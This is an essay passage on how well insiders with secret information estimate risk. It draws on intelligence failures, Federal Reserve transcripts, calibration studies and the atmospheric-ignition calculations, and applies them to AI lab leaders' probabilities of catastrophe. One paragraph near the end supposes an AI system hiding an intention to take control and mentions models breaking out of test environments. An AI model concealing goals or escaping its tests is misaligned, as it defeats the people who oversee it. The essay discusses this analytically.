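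The two leaders' caution probably made a deliberate war very unlikely, but the risk of an accidental one depended on junior officers whom nobody in Washington or Moscow was watching. Bundy based his 1% on the good sense of Kennedy and Khrushchev, so it looks too low once the submarines and tactical weapons are included. Kennedy's 33–50% looks too high if it refers to a Soviet decision to fight, since Khrushchev was trying to avoid war. The evidence isn't enough to tell whether the chance of nuclear war was, say, 3% or 20%.

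### What access was worth

Inside access helped Kennedy's advisers most in understanding their own side's intentions, but only a few of them had that access. Roughly half knew about the secret deal over Turkey. Nitze and Taylor were never told that Robert Kennedy had met Dobrynin, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson did not know about the deal even after he became president. An ExComm member who said war was likely might have been judging the Soviets, or might simply not have known what Kennedy was willing to give up.

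The advisers' access helped them far less in understanding the Soviets. They missed the tactical warheads, most of the troops and the nuclear torpedoes. They believed the Soviets had about 75 intercontinental missiles, when the real number was probably between 20 and 44. Hardly anyone in the meetings suggested that Khrushchev might be trying to protect Cuba from invasion, although the Soviets had said so publicly in September and some of those present knew about the CIA's secret raids on the island.

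The other governments did no better. Soviet intelligence officers in Washington claimed to have well-placed sources, but during the crisis they relied on a National Press Club bartender's false reports of an invasion. Castro was certain the Americans would attack and urged Khrushchev to use his missiles first. Washington had not decided to attack, and The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* argues that Castro's certainty greatly increased the danger he feared.

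Knowledge of the opponent may have been more useful than secret documents. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, was the only person in the room who knew the Soviets well. Kennedy expected Khrushchev to insist on a trade for the US missiles in Turkey. Thompson thought Khrushchev might accept a promise not to invade Cuba, and he persuaded the president to answer Khrushchev's earlier, milder letter. In remarks to Thompson's family preserved by the National Security Archive, Sorensen later gave him much of the credit for ending the crisis. Thompson's success was less clear than it seemed, because Robert Kennedy had also privately promised to remove the missiles in Turkey. But Khrushchev did drop his demand for a public trade, which was more than Kennedy had expected.

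Lab leaders, too, know far more about their own companies than about the rivals and governments on which much of the danger depends. In 1962, some of the decisive facts that insiders lacked were frightening and others were reassuring, so an outsider who knew only that something was hidden would have had no reason to raise or lower Kennedy's estimate. It would have been sensible to widen the range around that estimate enough to include Bundy's.

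## Other crises in which insiders' judgments were later checked

Kennedy's advisers in 1962 understood their own government far better than they understood Moscow, but one crisis can't show whether that is typical of insiders. Inquiries, declassified papers and journalists' interviews have revealed what insiders thought in five later cases: a surprise attack in 1973, a nuclear war scare in 1983, the start of the 2007–08 financial crisis, and two judgments about Russia in 2022.

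### Israel's "low probability" of war, October 1973

On Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had received many reports warning of an attack and had watched both armies gather at the front in numbers that the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, called unprecedented. Yet on October 5 military intelligence still rated war as having a "low probability", or even "lower than low".

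The commission blamed a well-established assumption, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Analysts who believed this explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive.

Their reading was not absurd. Eliyahu Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told the commission that Egypt had massed troops for drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. An officer who sees the same thing a fourth time, he said, takes it "as data of a drill" (The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*). Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from so short a record. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at

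(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no wars in three build-ups, the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. An analyst could fairly call 20% "low", but hardly "lower than low". The rule also assumes that the fourth build-up was like the others, but it was larger and came with more warnings.

Zeira's branch had better evidence than troop movements but discounted it. Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of war on October 1, but Zeira was unsure whether to trust him. Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War* reports that a week before the attack, the branch received a report of an Egyptian plan to cross the Suez Canal and did not pass it to the chief of staff because it seemed illogical. An intelligence officer who predicted a Syrian attack was reprimanded, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. Ministers had no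 second opinion because no other Israeli body evaluated intelligence.

On the night before the attack, Marwan met the head of the Mossad in London, and the resulting telegram finally moved official opinion from "low probability" to near certainty within hours (Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*). Israel's leaders then expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at about 2 p.m. Few other sources could have told them as much, because two days before the war at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*.

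The low estimate did so much damage because the army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without the reserves. It had no such plan because it relied completely on Zeira's promise that he could always give enough notice to call them up. The Agranat Commission found no basis for the promise. It also thought the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, based on the information he already had.

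American analysts made a similar mistake. A CIA memorandum gave Syria "no hope of success" if it tried to win back the Golan Heights by force (WGBH's *The CIA and the Hazards of Middle East Forecasting*, 2013). Syria attacked anyway, and it did fail to win them back.

### Soviet fear during Able Archer, 1983–84

In November 1983, NATO forces rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had been looking since 1981 for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. American officers noticed unusual military activity in the Soviet bloc during the exercise but couldn't tell whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real strike. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, advised against responding to the activity, which stopped when the exercise ended.

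Over the following months, US agencies reached different conclusions about how anxious the Soviets were, according to an official history posted by the National Security Archive. One report concluded that Moscow did not seem to expect a war soon, "contrary to the impression conveyed by Soviet propaganda". A special intelligence estimate in May 1984 also found that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict.

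These analysts were judging other people's alarm, much as the public now judges the alarm of lab leaders. The Soviet Union was campaigning against new American missiles in Western Europe, so its leaders had an obvious reason to sound frightened, whether or not they were.

In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the work of US intelligence agencies, came to a much more worried view. The United States, it wrote, "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Its report stayed secret until October 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained it after a 12-year fight (The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). The Australian strategist Paul Dibb, who had already studied 57 US intelligence documents on the period, read the report as a damning account of how poorly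 American agencies understood the Soviet Union. The title of his article asks whether this was *America’s greatest intelligence failure?*

Dibb may be right, but the board's report doesn't settle the matter. It shows a second group of American insiders disagreeing with the first, and American files are a poor guide to what people in Moscow feared. The historian Simon Miles, who has worked with records from the Soviet side, is among the scholars who doubt that the exercise brought the world close to war. If he is right, the 1984 estimate was roughly correct and the 1990 review was wrong. Historians still disagree after forty years and the release of thousands of pages, so the 1984 analysts should at least have been less certain.

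### The Federal Reserve and the 2007 recession

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks and can see confidential information about their finances. It publishes full transcripts of its policy meetings after five years, so anyone can read what officials told each other as the financial crisis began.

At the start of 2007, many Federal Reserve officials, including the chairman, Ben Bernanke, thought that one of the biggest risks was the economy growing too fast, according to CNNMoney (2013). Later that year, Bernanke told colleagues that he did not "expect insolvency or near insolvency among major financial institutions". At the same meeting, the economist Dave Stockton said that the staff's forecasts amounted to a "pretty benign picture" (Washington Examiner, *Transcripts show Fed underestimated crisis in 2007*). In December, officials expected a mild slowdown rather than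 a recession. Economists later dated the start of the recession to that month (The Japan Times, *Fed stayed optimistic in '07 even as warnings appeared*, 2013). The economy lost 8.7 million jobs over the next two years, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008.

Officials could not have predicted from confidential bank data how the crisis would spread. A bank's books list what it owns and owes, but its survival in a panic depends on whether other institutions keep lending to it, and that depends on how frightened they are about their own lenders. By October 2008, Bernanke was telling colleagues that the problem was "not a single market", because virtually all markets were failing or under extreme stress (CNNMoney's *Federal Reserve underestimated the crisis*, 2014).

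Some officials did better than others with the same information. In June 2007, Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, called housing a "600-pound gorilla in the room" (quoted by the economics blog Calculated Risk, 2013). Timothy Geithner of the New York Fed said at one meeting before the recession that "the panic has receded" (Inquirer's *Transcripts show Fed underestimated crisis in 2007*), but by December he was among those who were worried. The economist Justin Wolfers found the split "rather startling" and hard to explain, "given that they’re all looking at the same data" (Marketplace's *Fed transcripts from 2007 show divided board*, 2013). In June, Yellen was worried about falling house prices and missed mortgage payments, which people outside the Fed could also follow. Since her colleagues had the same access, her advantage over them seems to have been judgment.

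The officials had cut interest rates three times by the end of 2007, so they were not ignoring the danger, and someone who expects a slowdown may still give a recession a 40% chance. The quoted remarks include no numerical probabilities, so no one can calculate how badly calibrated the speakers were. But Bernanke's statement about insolvency was specific, and it was wrong within a year.

### The invasion of Ukraine, February 2022

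American and British intelligence agencies warned from late 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many people doubted them, partly because the agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Ukraine's government and French military intelligence remained unconvinced until just before Russia invaded on February 24, 2022.

Anybody with satellite photographs could see Russian troops near Ukraine's border. London and Washington also had evidence that Russia was finalising its invasion plans (BBC's *Ukraine*). In November 2021, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to tell the Russians that Washington knew what they were planning.

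The agencies may have learned of the plans without hearing President Vladimir Putin discuss them. In March, former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could intercept Putin's own communications, and thought it more likely that the agencies had listened to people below him. As Putin gave orders, more officials had to know, and they had to tell others. A large invasion is therefore hard to keep secret, though Egypt kept one secret in 1973 by not telling most of its officers until shortly before the attack.

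The same agencies then badly misjudged the war. The Intercept reported in October 2022 that they had predicted Kyiv would fall in a week or two at most, and that the United States had secretly pulled some of its intelligence personnel out of Ukraine. The CIA was already planning to support an insurgency against a victorious Russia. A former senior official said that the agency "got it completely wrong". In *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure*, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) call the invasion "a shock but not a surprise". The subtitle refers to the forecasts of how the invasion would go.

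The same agencies made both forecasts in the same weeks, so better analysts or better access can't explain the difference. They could predict the invasion by finding out what Putin had decided, but to predict its outcome they had to judge how hard Ukrainians would fight and how well Russian units would perform, which nobody in Moscow knew either. Reading the Russian plan may even have misled them, since it presumably assumed a quick victory.

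### The 50% chance of nuclear use, autumn 2022

By late September 2022, Ukraine had driven Russian forces back in the north-east and was turning towards the southern city of Kherson. American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded 30,000 Russian troops there, according to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), as described in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. Woodward wrote that the assessment came from the best sources and methods. Two senior officials later said that the US government had begun "preparing rigorously" for a strike, according to Sciutto's *US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*.

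The government also knew that senior Russian officials had discussed using such weapons. Bugos (2022), in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, reported that some American officials thought Russia was seriously considering using them, while others saw no intent to do so. Putin had not taken part in the discussions, and the agencies that monitored Russia's nuclear forces found no sign of imminent use.

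As with Kennedy's odds, the number has lost some of its meaning in retelling. Woodward told CBS News, in *Bob Woodward on "War"*, that the intelligence agencies "concluded that there was a 50 percent chance, and that scared everyone". CBS mentioned a Russian rout as the trigger, but the quotation itself doesn't include that condition. A summary of Kühn's *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (2026) gives the likelihood of Russian nuclear use as "fifty percent or higher", also without a condition.

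The condition was never met. In November the Russians withdrew from Kherson in relatively good order, and probably lost tens of vehicles rather than hundreds (Kyiv Post). Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but this doesn't count against the forecast. Write C for "Ukraine surrounds the troops" and N for "Russia uses a nuclear weapon". The forecast was that P(N given C) = 50%. What happened was neither C nor N, and the probability of that is

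P(not C) × P(not N given not C).

The 50% does not appear in this expression. Two analysts who agreed on everything else could have put P(N given C) at 5% and 95% and still given the same probability to what happened, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1. For this reason, prediction markets on conditional questions cancel the bets and return the money if the condition fails.

If there had been an encirclement, people could have scored the forecast, but they would have learned little from the score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A rival who had said 10% would have scored 0.01 if Russia held back and 0.81 if it did not.

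The overall chance of nuclear use was lower than 50% unless an encirclement was certain or Russia was just as likely to strike without one. In January 2025, Antony Blinken, the secretary of state at the time of the crisis, said: "Even if the probability went from 5 to 15%", nothing was more serious (The Kyiv Independent's *China may have stopped Putin from using nuclear weapons, Blinken says*). Those figures can fit with Woodward's, because

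P(N) = P(C) × P(N given C) + P(not C) × P(N given not C).

If Ukraine had a 29% chance of surrounding the troops and the risk without an encirclement was 1%, the total risk was about 15%. Blinken's "even if" makes it unclear whether he was reporting an estimate or emphasizing the stakes.

Outsiders had been giving similar figures in public. Nelson and Montgomery (2022) found estimates ranging from 10–20% to 20–25% and suspected that some analysts had inflated theirs to push policymakers into acting. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, was calmer. In the title of his October article, he called a strike "not a threat", then added "at least not yet" (Podvig, 2022). If Blinken's 15% was a real estimate, the government had used secret intelligence to reach an overall probability that a newspaper reader could also have reached.

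The warning may also have gone untested because Washington acted on it. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025) relays a claim, attributed to Woodward's book, that Washington made Ukraine let the Russians leave Kherson because it feared a nuclear strike. The report is weak evidence because it is third-hand, taken from a Telegram post about the book. But a government that believes a conditional warning has good reason to avoid the condition, so the warnings people take most seriously are the least likely to be tested. Paul Christiano's warning that people will lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment could also go untested, because people might listen to him and wait.

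Newer testimony has not settled how close Putin came to using a nuclear weapon, and better evidence would have to come from Moscow. Blinken said there was reason to believe that China had told Russia "Don't go there". Rose Gottemoeller, a former senior NATO official, told a Dublin conference in July 2026 that she believed Putin had been prepared for a nuclear strike (The Irish Times, *Putin was talked out of using nuclear weapon against Ukraine*, 2026). She had left NATO in 2019, so her old post gave her no access to the 2022 intelligence. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) reviewed the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and found that, without verifiable evidence, each could partly explain Russia's restraint.

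### Secret plans and uncertain systems

Inside access seems to have helped most when there was already a plan that a spy could discover, and least when the answer depended on how people would react or on a system that nobody understood.

| Question | What the answer depended on | Insiders' judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Egypt and Syria attack in 1973? | A plan already made | "Low probability" until the last night | Wrong |
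| Did Soviet leaders fear an attack in 1983? | The private beliefs of a few people | Little genuine fear | Disputed |
| Would the US enter a recession in 2007? | Reactions across the financial system | A mild slowdown | Wrong |
| Would Russia invade Ukraine in 2022? | A plan already made | Yes | Right |
| Would Kyiv fall quickly? | How both sides would fight | Within a week or two | Wrong |
| Would Russia use nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded its troops? | A decision probably not yet made | 50% | Never tested |

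The 1973 war fits this pattern only partly. Egypt planned to attack and Israel had a source who knew of the plan, yet Israel's estimate of the chance of war stayed low for days after the first warning. Secret information does little to improve analysts' judgment when they already hold a theory that explains it away.

Some questions about AI are like the question of whether Russia would invade, in that insiders already know the answer and outsiders don't. Examples include how capable a finished but unreleased model is and when a company intends to train its next one. A lab leader's claim that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks deserves much more trust than a claim that AI has a 20% chance of ending civilisation.

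The probability of catastrophe mostly depends on future events, such as how new systems will behave and how governments and rivals will respond. Like the Federal Reserve in 2007, lab leaders have excellent data on individual parts of a system, but the danger comes largely from how the parts will interact. Lab leaders may be worse off, because the Fed could at least study earlier banking panics.

One route to catastrophe, in which an AI system is already hiding an intention to take control, is more like 1973. The intention would already exist, so the staff who can inspect the model and its records would have the best chance of finding it. They could also miss it for Zeira's reason. After several incidents in which models broke out of test environments without any hostile purpose, staff might naturally assume that the next one had no hostile purpose either. No lab leader has claimed to have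 found such an intention, so their probabilities are uncertain estimates rather than reports of something they found.

The share of right answers in the table does not show how often insiders are right, because people remember these cases for their drama, and governments investigate disasters far more often than uneventful periods. Suppose a perfectly calibrated intelligence agency calls war "unlikely" on 100 occasions, meaning a 5% chance each time. About five wars will follow, and each may lead to an official inquiry, books and a place in lists of intelligence failures. Someone who read only about those five would conclude that the agency was always wrong. To find out how often officials with secret information are right, researchers have to collect their forecasts before anyone knows which ones will matter.

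## How well calibrated are officials with secret information?

Governments rarely keep the records that would answer this question. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Without such checks, nobody can say whether the agencies' famous failures are typical. A few researchers have nonetheless collected and scored hundreds or thousands of judgments. They disagree about whether officials are overconfident or underconfident, largely because they measured different kinds of judgment.

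### What a "serious possibility" meant

Most intelligence analysts express probabilities in words, which makes their calibration hard to measure. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the sentence, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all worked on the text and believed that they agreed. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

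The most worried member's odds of an attack were 16 times those of the least worried. No attack came, but that doesn't show whether the estimate was any good. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 20% forecast would have scored 0.04 and an 80% forecast 0.64.

Kent proposed a table of fixed meanings, such as 75%, give or take 12 points, for "probable". Colleagues he called "poets" resisted, and the agencies never adopted it as a standard glossary. A later CIA survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

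### Fifteen Canadian analysts

The best record in this literature belongs to a small Canadian unit that did use numbers. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of its forecasts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made them between March 2005 and December 2011, and put a number from 0 to 10 beside each one in internal versions of their reports. One forecast was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts later determined what had happened.

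The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

average score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would score 0.240. The Canadian analysts cut that by 0.182, or 76%, by telling likely events from unlikely ones. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, the equivalent figure for the best political experts was about 20%. Poor calibration added only 0.016 to the Canadians' score.

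What error there was came mostly from too little confidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of it by making every forecast more extreme:

corrected odds = (stated odds)^2.2

The formula turns a 75% forecast, or odds of 3 to 1, into 92%, or about 11 to 1, and lowers a 25% forecast to 8%. This adjustment shrank the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The analysts had been most timid on the hardest and most important questions, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to a professional habit of caution. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they translated verbal forecasts into numbers and found the same pattern in the 2,013 they could score.

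These results somewhat overstate the analysts' accuracy. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts in vague words such as "could", and about a fifth of the numerical ones because the outcome was unclear. Neither exclusion mattered much. When they counted the vague forecasts as 50%, the average score rose only to 0.097. They also left out conditional forecasts, about 15% of all the judgments in the reports, so they would not have scored an estimate like the 50% chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine surrounded the troops at Kherson. And analysts presumably had some freedom to choose what to predict, which could improve their scores if they chose easy questions, such as whether a stable government would survive the next few months. But the Canadian analysts were good at telling apart events that would and wouldn't happen even on the forecasts that experts had rated as harder, so easy questions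 can't explain all of their success.

### Two thousand officials without their files

Officials do far worse when a researcher picks the questions and wants an immediate answer. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners studying at four defence colleges. Each gave the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most of the statements were about the present, for example whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Such questions have a definite answer that the official may not know, as when American officials had to judge in 2011 whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad.

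When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

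The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 question versions of this kind, they added up to 110%. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Interviewers ask lab leaders for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, and seldom for the chance that it doesn't, so the same bias could easily add a few percentage points to their answers.

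The officials answered the survey from memory, on dozens of subjects, and nobody's career depended on the result. The Canadian analysts, by contrast, were specialists who consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to a manager with the final say. Friedman thinks this way of working may restrain people's natural overconfidence and even overcorrect for it.

Other explanations fit less well. The officials were even more overconfident on the 2,546 judgments that were forecasts than on the questions about facts, which made up most of the survey. Secret information probably made little difference to their answers, since they had no files in front of them. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took one of the same surveys and were about as overconfident. Habit seems to be part of the problem. Officials who first spent two minutes reading about earlier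 groups' overconfidence had a better average score (0.274) than those who didn't (0.291).

### When reviewed reports did badly

Careful review does not guarantee good calibration, however. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, examined 99 predictions from 41 US intelligence reports. Each report gave the agreed view of leading analysts from several agencies. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five other experienced analysts inferred a probability for each event. Those probabilities averaged roughly 43%, but only about 18% of the events happened.

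Some of that error may have come from the readers. On 83 questions, at least two of them interpreted the same report, and on 22 of these their probabilities differed by 50 points or more. Kent had described the same problem sixty years earlier. Mandel's reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that the readers' interpretations closely followed their own opinions. If so, the study partly tested the five readers' own judgment. Stastny and Lehner themselves suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

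They also recorded how each reader's own probability changed after reading a report. Someone who hears a lab leader's number faces a similar problem. In 153 cases, readers moved toward the report's forecast. They became more accurate in 72 and less accurate in 81, so following the experts' conclusion didn't help. In another 37 cases, readers moved away from the forecast, and 32 of those changes made them more accurate. These readers had apparently learned something from the report's evidence that its forecast did not reflect. The 37 cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a lab leader's reasons may be more useful to a listener than the percentage.

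### Did outsiders beat analysts with secrets by 30%?

In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters in a government project, who came from universities and elsewhere, had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepted communications. People have since repeated this claim as a victory for superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. If the claim were right, a lab leader's access to unreleased models might matter very little compared with an outsider's forecasting skill.

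The project was a four-year forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. Meanwhile, officials with security clearances were trading on a classified prediction market, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens is treated as the probability of that event. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there before its funding ended in 2020 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). The market was a respectable benchmark for the volunteers, since its probabilities on Stastny and Lehner's 99 questions were on average 11 points closer to the truth than those inferred from the reports.

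The usual evidence for the claim is a comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. On 139 questions from 2013–14, the Good Judgment Project's best method had an average error score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the classified market, an advantage of 34.7%. This comparison was probably not Ignatius's source. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, note that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when he wrote.

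The comparison doesn't support the popular version of the claim. The winning method pooled the superforecasters' forecasts with those of the project's ordinary volunteers. It also gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. The analysts' market had none of these adjustments. Leech and Yagudin (2022) argue in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that the pooling method probably explains part of the gap. When the outsiders also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

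The analysts may not have been forecasting in their own fields, either. One reader of Leech and Yagudin's post, who had co-written a white paper on such markets, pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble. Good Judgment's representatives concede they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

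The two markets nearly tied, which suggests that access to secret intelligence helped little on average across a broad mix of world events. If the intelligence had been a large advantage on most of the questions, the people with access should have won clearly, since both sides used similar methods. Access could still have been decisive on a few questions, because a case like the 2022 invasion of Ukraine would not stand out in an average over 139 questions.

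### Correcting a lab leader's number

Overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, so correcting a lab leader's 20% for overconfidence means raising it rather than lowering it. The studies imply quite different corrections for low estimates.

| Judgments | Low estimate | How often true | High estimate | How often true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian forecasts (Mandel and Barnes) | 25% | About 8%, by their formula | 75% | About 92%, by their formula |
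| Officials' survey answers (Friedman) | 10% | 32% | 90% | 57% |
| US intelligence reports (Stastny and Lehner) | 20–40% | 3% | 60–80% | 33% |
| Classified prediction market (Stastny and Lehner) | 20–40% | 11% | 60–80% | 27% |

Applying the pattern in Friedman's survey to Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" would raise it to over 30%. The American reports suggest cutting a figure like Dario Amodei's 25% almost to nothing. These corrections differ largely because the questions had different base rates. Roughly half of Friedman's statements were true, so answers near 10% were mostly too low, whereas fewer than a fifth of Stastny and Lehner's events happened, so forecasts of 30% were mostly too high. An overconfident forecaster's estimates should move towards the usual frequency for that kind of question, but nobody knows that frequency for AI catastrophe.

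The Canadian analysts' good calibration doesn't transfer to lab leaders either. The analysts made about a hundred forecasts each, most of which resolved within about a year, under managers who could challenge every number. They got no formal scores, but they could see whether their forecasts came true. A lab leader estimating the probability of catastrophe has no past outcomes to learn from. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, notes that weather forecasters predict rain over the next few days well because they get quick and frequent feedback, but do worse on rarer events such as tornadoes. She adds that overconfidence flourishes when nobody is sure how a new technology will perform, especially among its early advocates. Such overconfidence would tend to make those advocates understate the danger.

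Most of the lab leaders' numbers are more like the answers in Friedman's survey than a reviewed intelligence estimate, because no colleague had to approve them before they became public. Amodei gave his in interviews and Hubinger gave his in a personal post, while Anthropic's carefully reviewed prospectus apparently contained none. Unlike the surveyed officials, though, the lab leaders may have thought about the question for years.

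Lab leaders' comparisons may be more reliable than their percentages. Friedman's officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones even though their probabilities were badly off, and the senior Canadian analysts did this better than the junior ones. A listener can reasonably take a safety researcher's ranking of two models or two dangers seriously while putting little trust in the difference between estimates of 10% and 25%.

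## When builders and operators estimate the risk of their own technology

Unlike intelligence analysts, who mostly judge what other people will do, lab leaders are judging a technology they build and earn their living from, which could bias their estimates in either direction. Physicists, engineers and managers have also estimated the risks of their own bombs, nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Later experience has tested several of those estimates, and most of the ones people remember were too low.

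### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists at Berkeley were studying how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculation. In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

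Teller, Emil Konopinski and a third physicist, Marvin, set out the argument in full in LA-602, a 1946 report that Los Alamos National Laboratory later released. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. The three physicists therefore compared losses with gains:

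safety factor = energy lost / energy produced.

If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" by assuming that nuclei reacted whenever they collided hard enough and that the energy from each reaction stayed where it was released. Even then the factor never fell below about 1.6, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan reproduces. It got that low only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

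Later calculations agreed with them. Teller asked another group to redo the work from first principles in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that a runaway reaction would require the oceans to contain 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, and a bomb of 200 million megatons.

The "three in a million" probability has a much weaker basis. It comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes it as a threshold: Compton would go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead gives a calculated result of slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. When the physicist H.C. Dudley revived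 the story in 1975 as a probability of three in a million, Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" (Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations. If so, the best-known estimate of the risk came from an administrator who was more worried than the people who had done the calculations. But Bethe may have become more certain over the years. In March 1946 he called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946), and Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the doubts of 1945.

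"Impossible" was the right answer, but nobody could have been quite that sure in 1945, because a calculation can contain a mistake. If a sound calculation rules ignition out, the remaining risk is

P(ignition) = P(calculation wrong) × P(ignition given calculation wrong).

Suppose a careful observer put the chance of a serious error in the calculation at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the air would burn if there was one also at 1 in 1,000. The combined chance is one in a million, three times the smaller version of Compton's figure. A probability that low mostly reflects trust in the people who did the calculation. Nine years after the first bomb, physicists from the same laboratory got an important calculation badly wrong.

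### Castle Bravo

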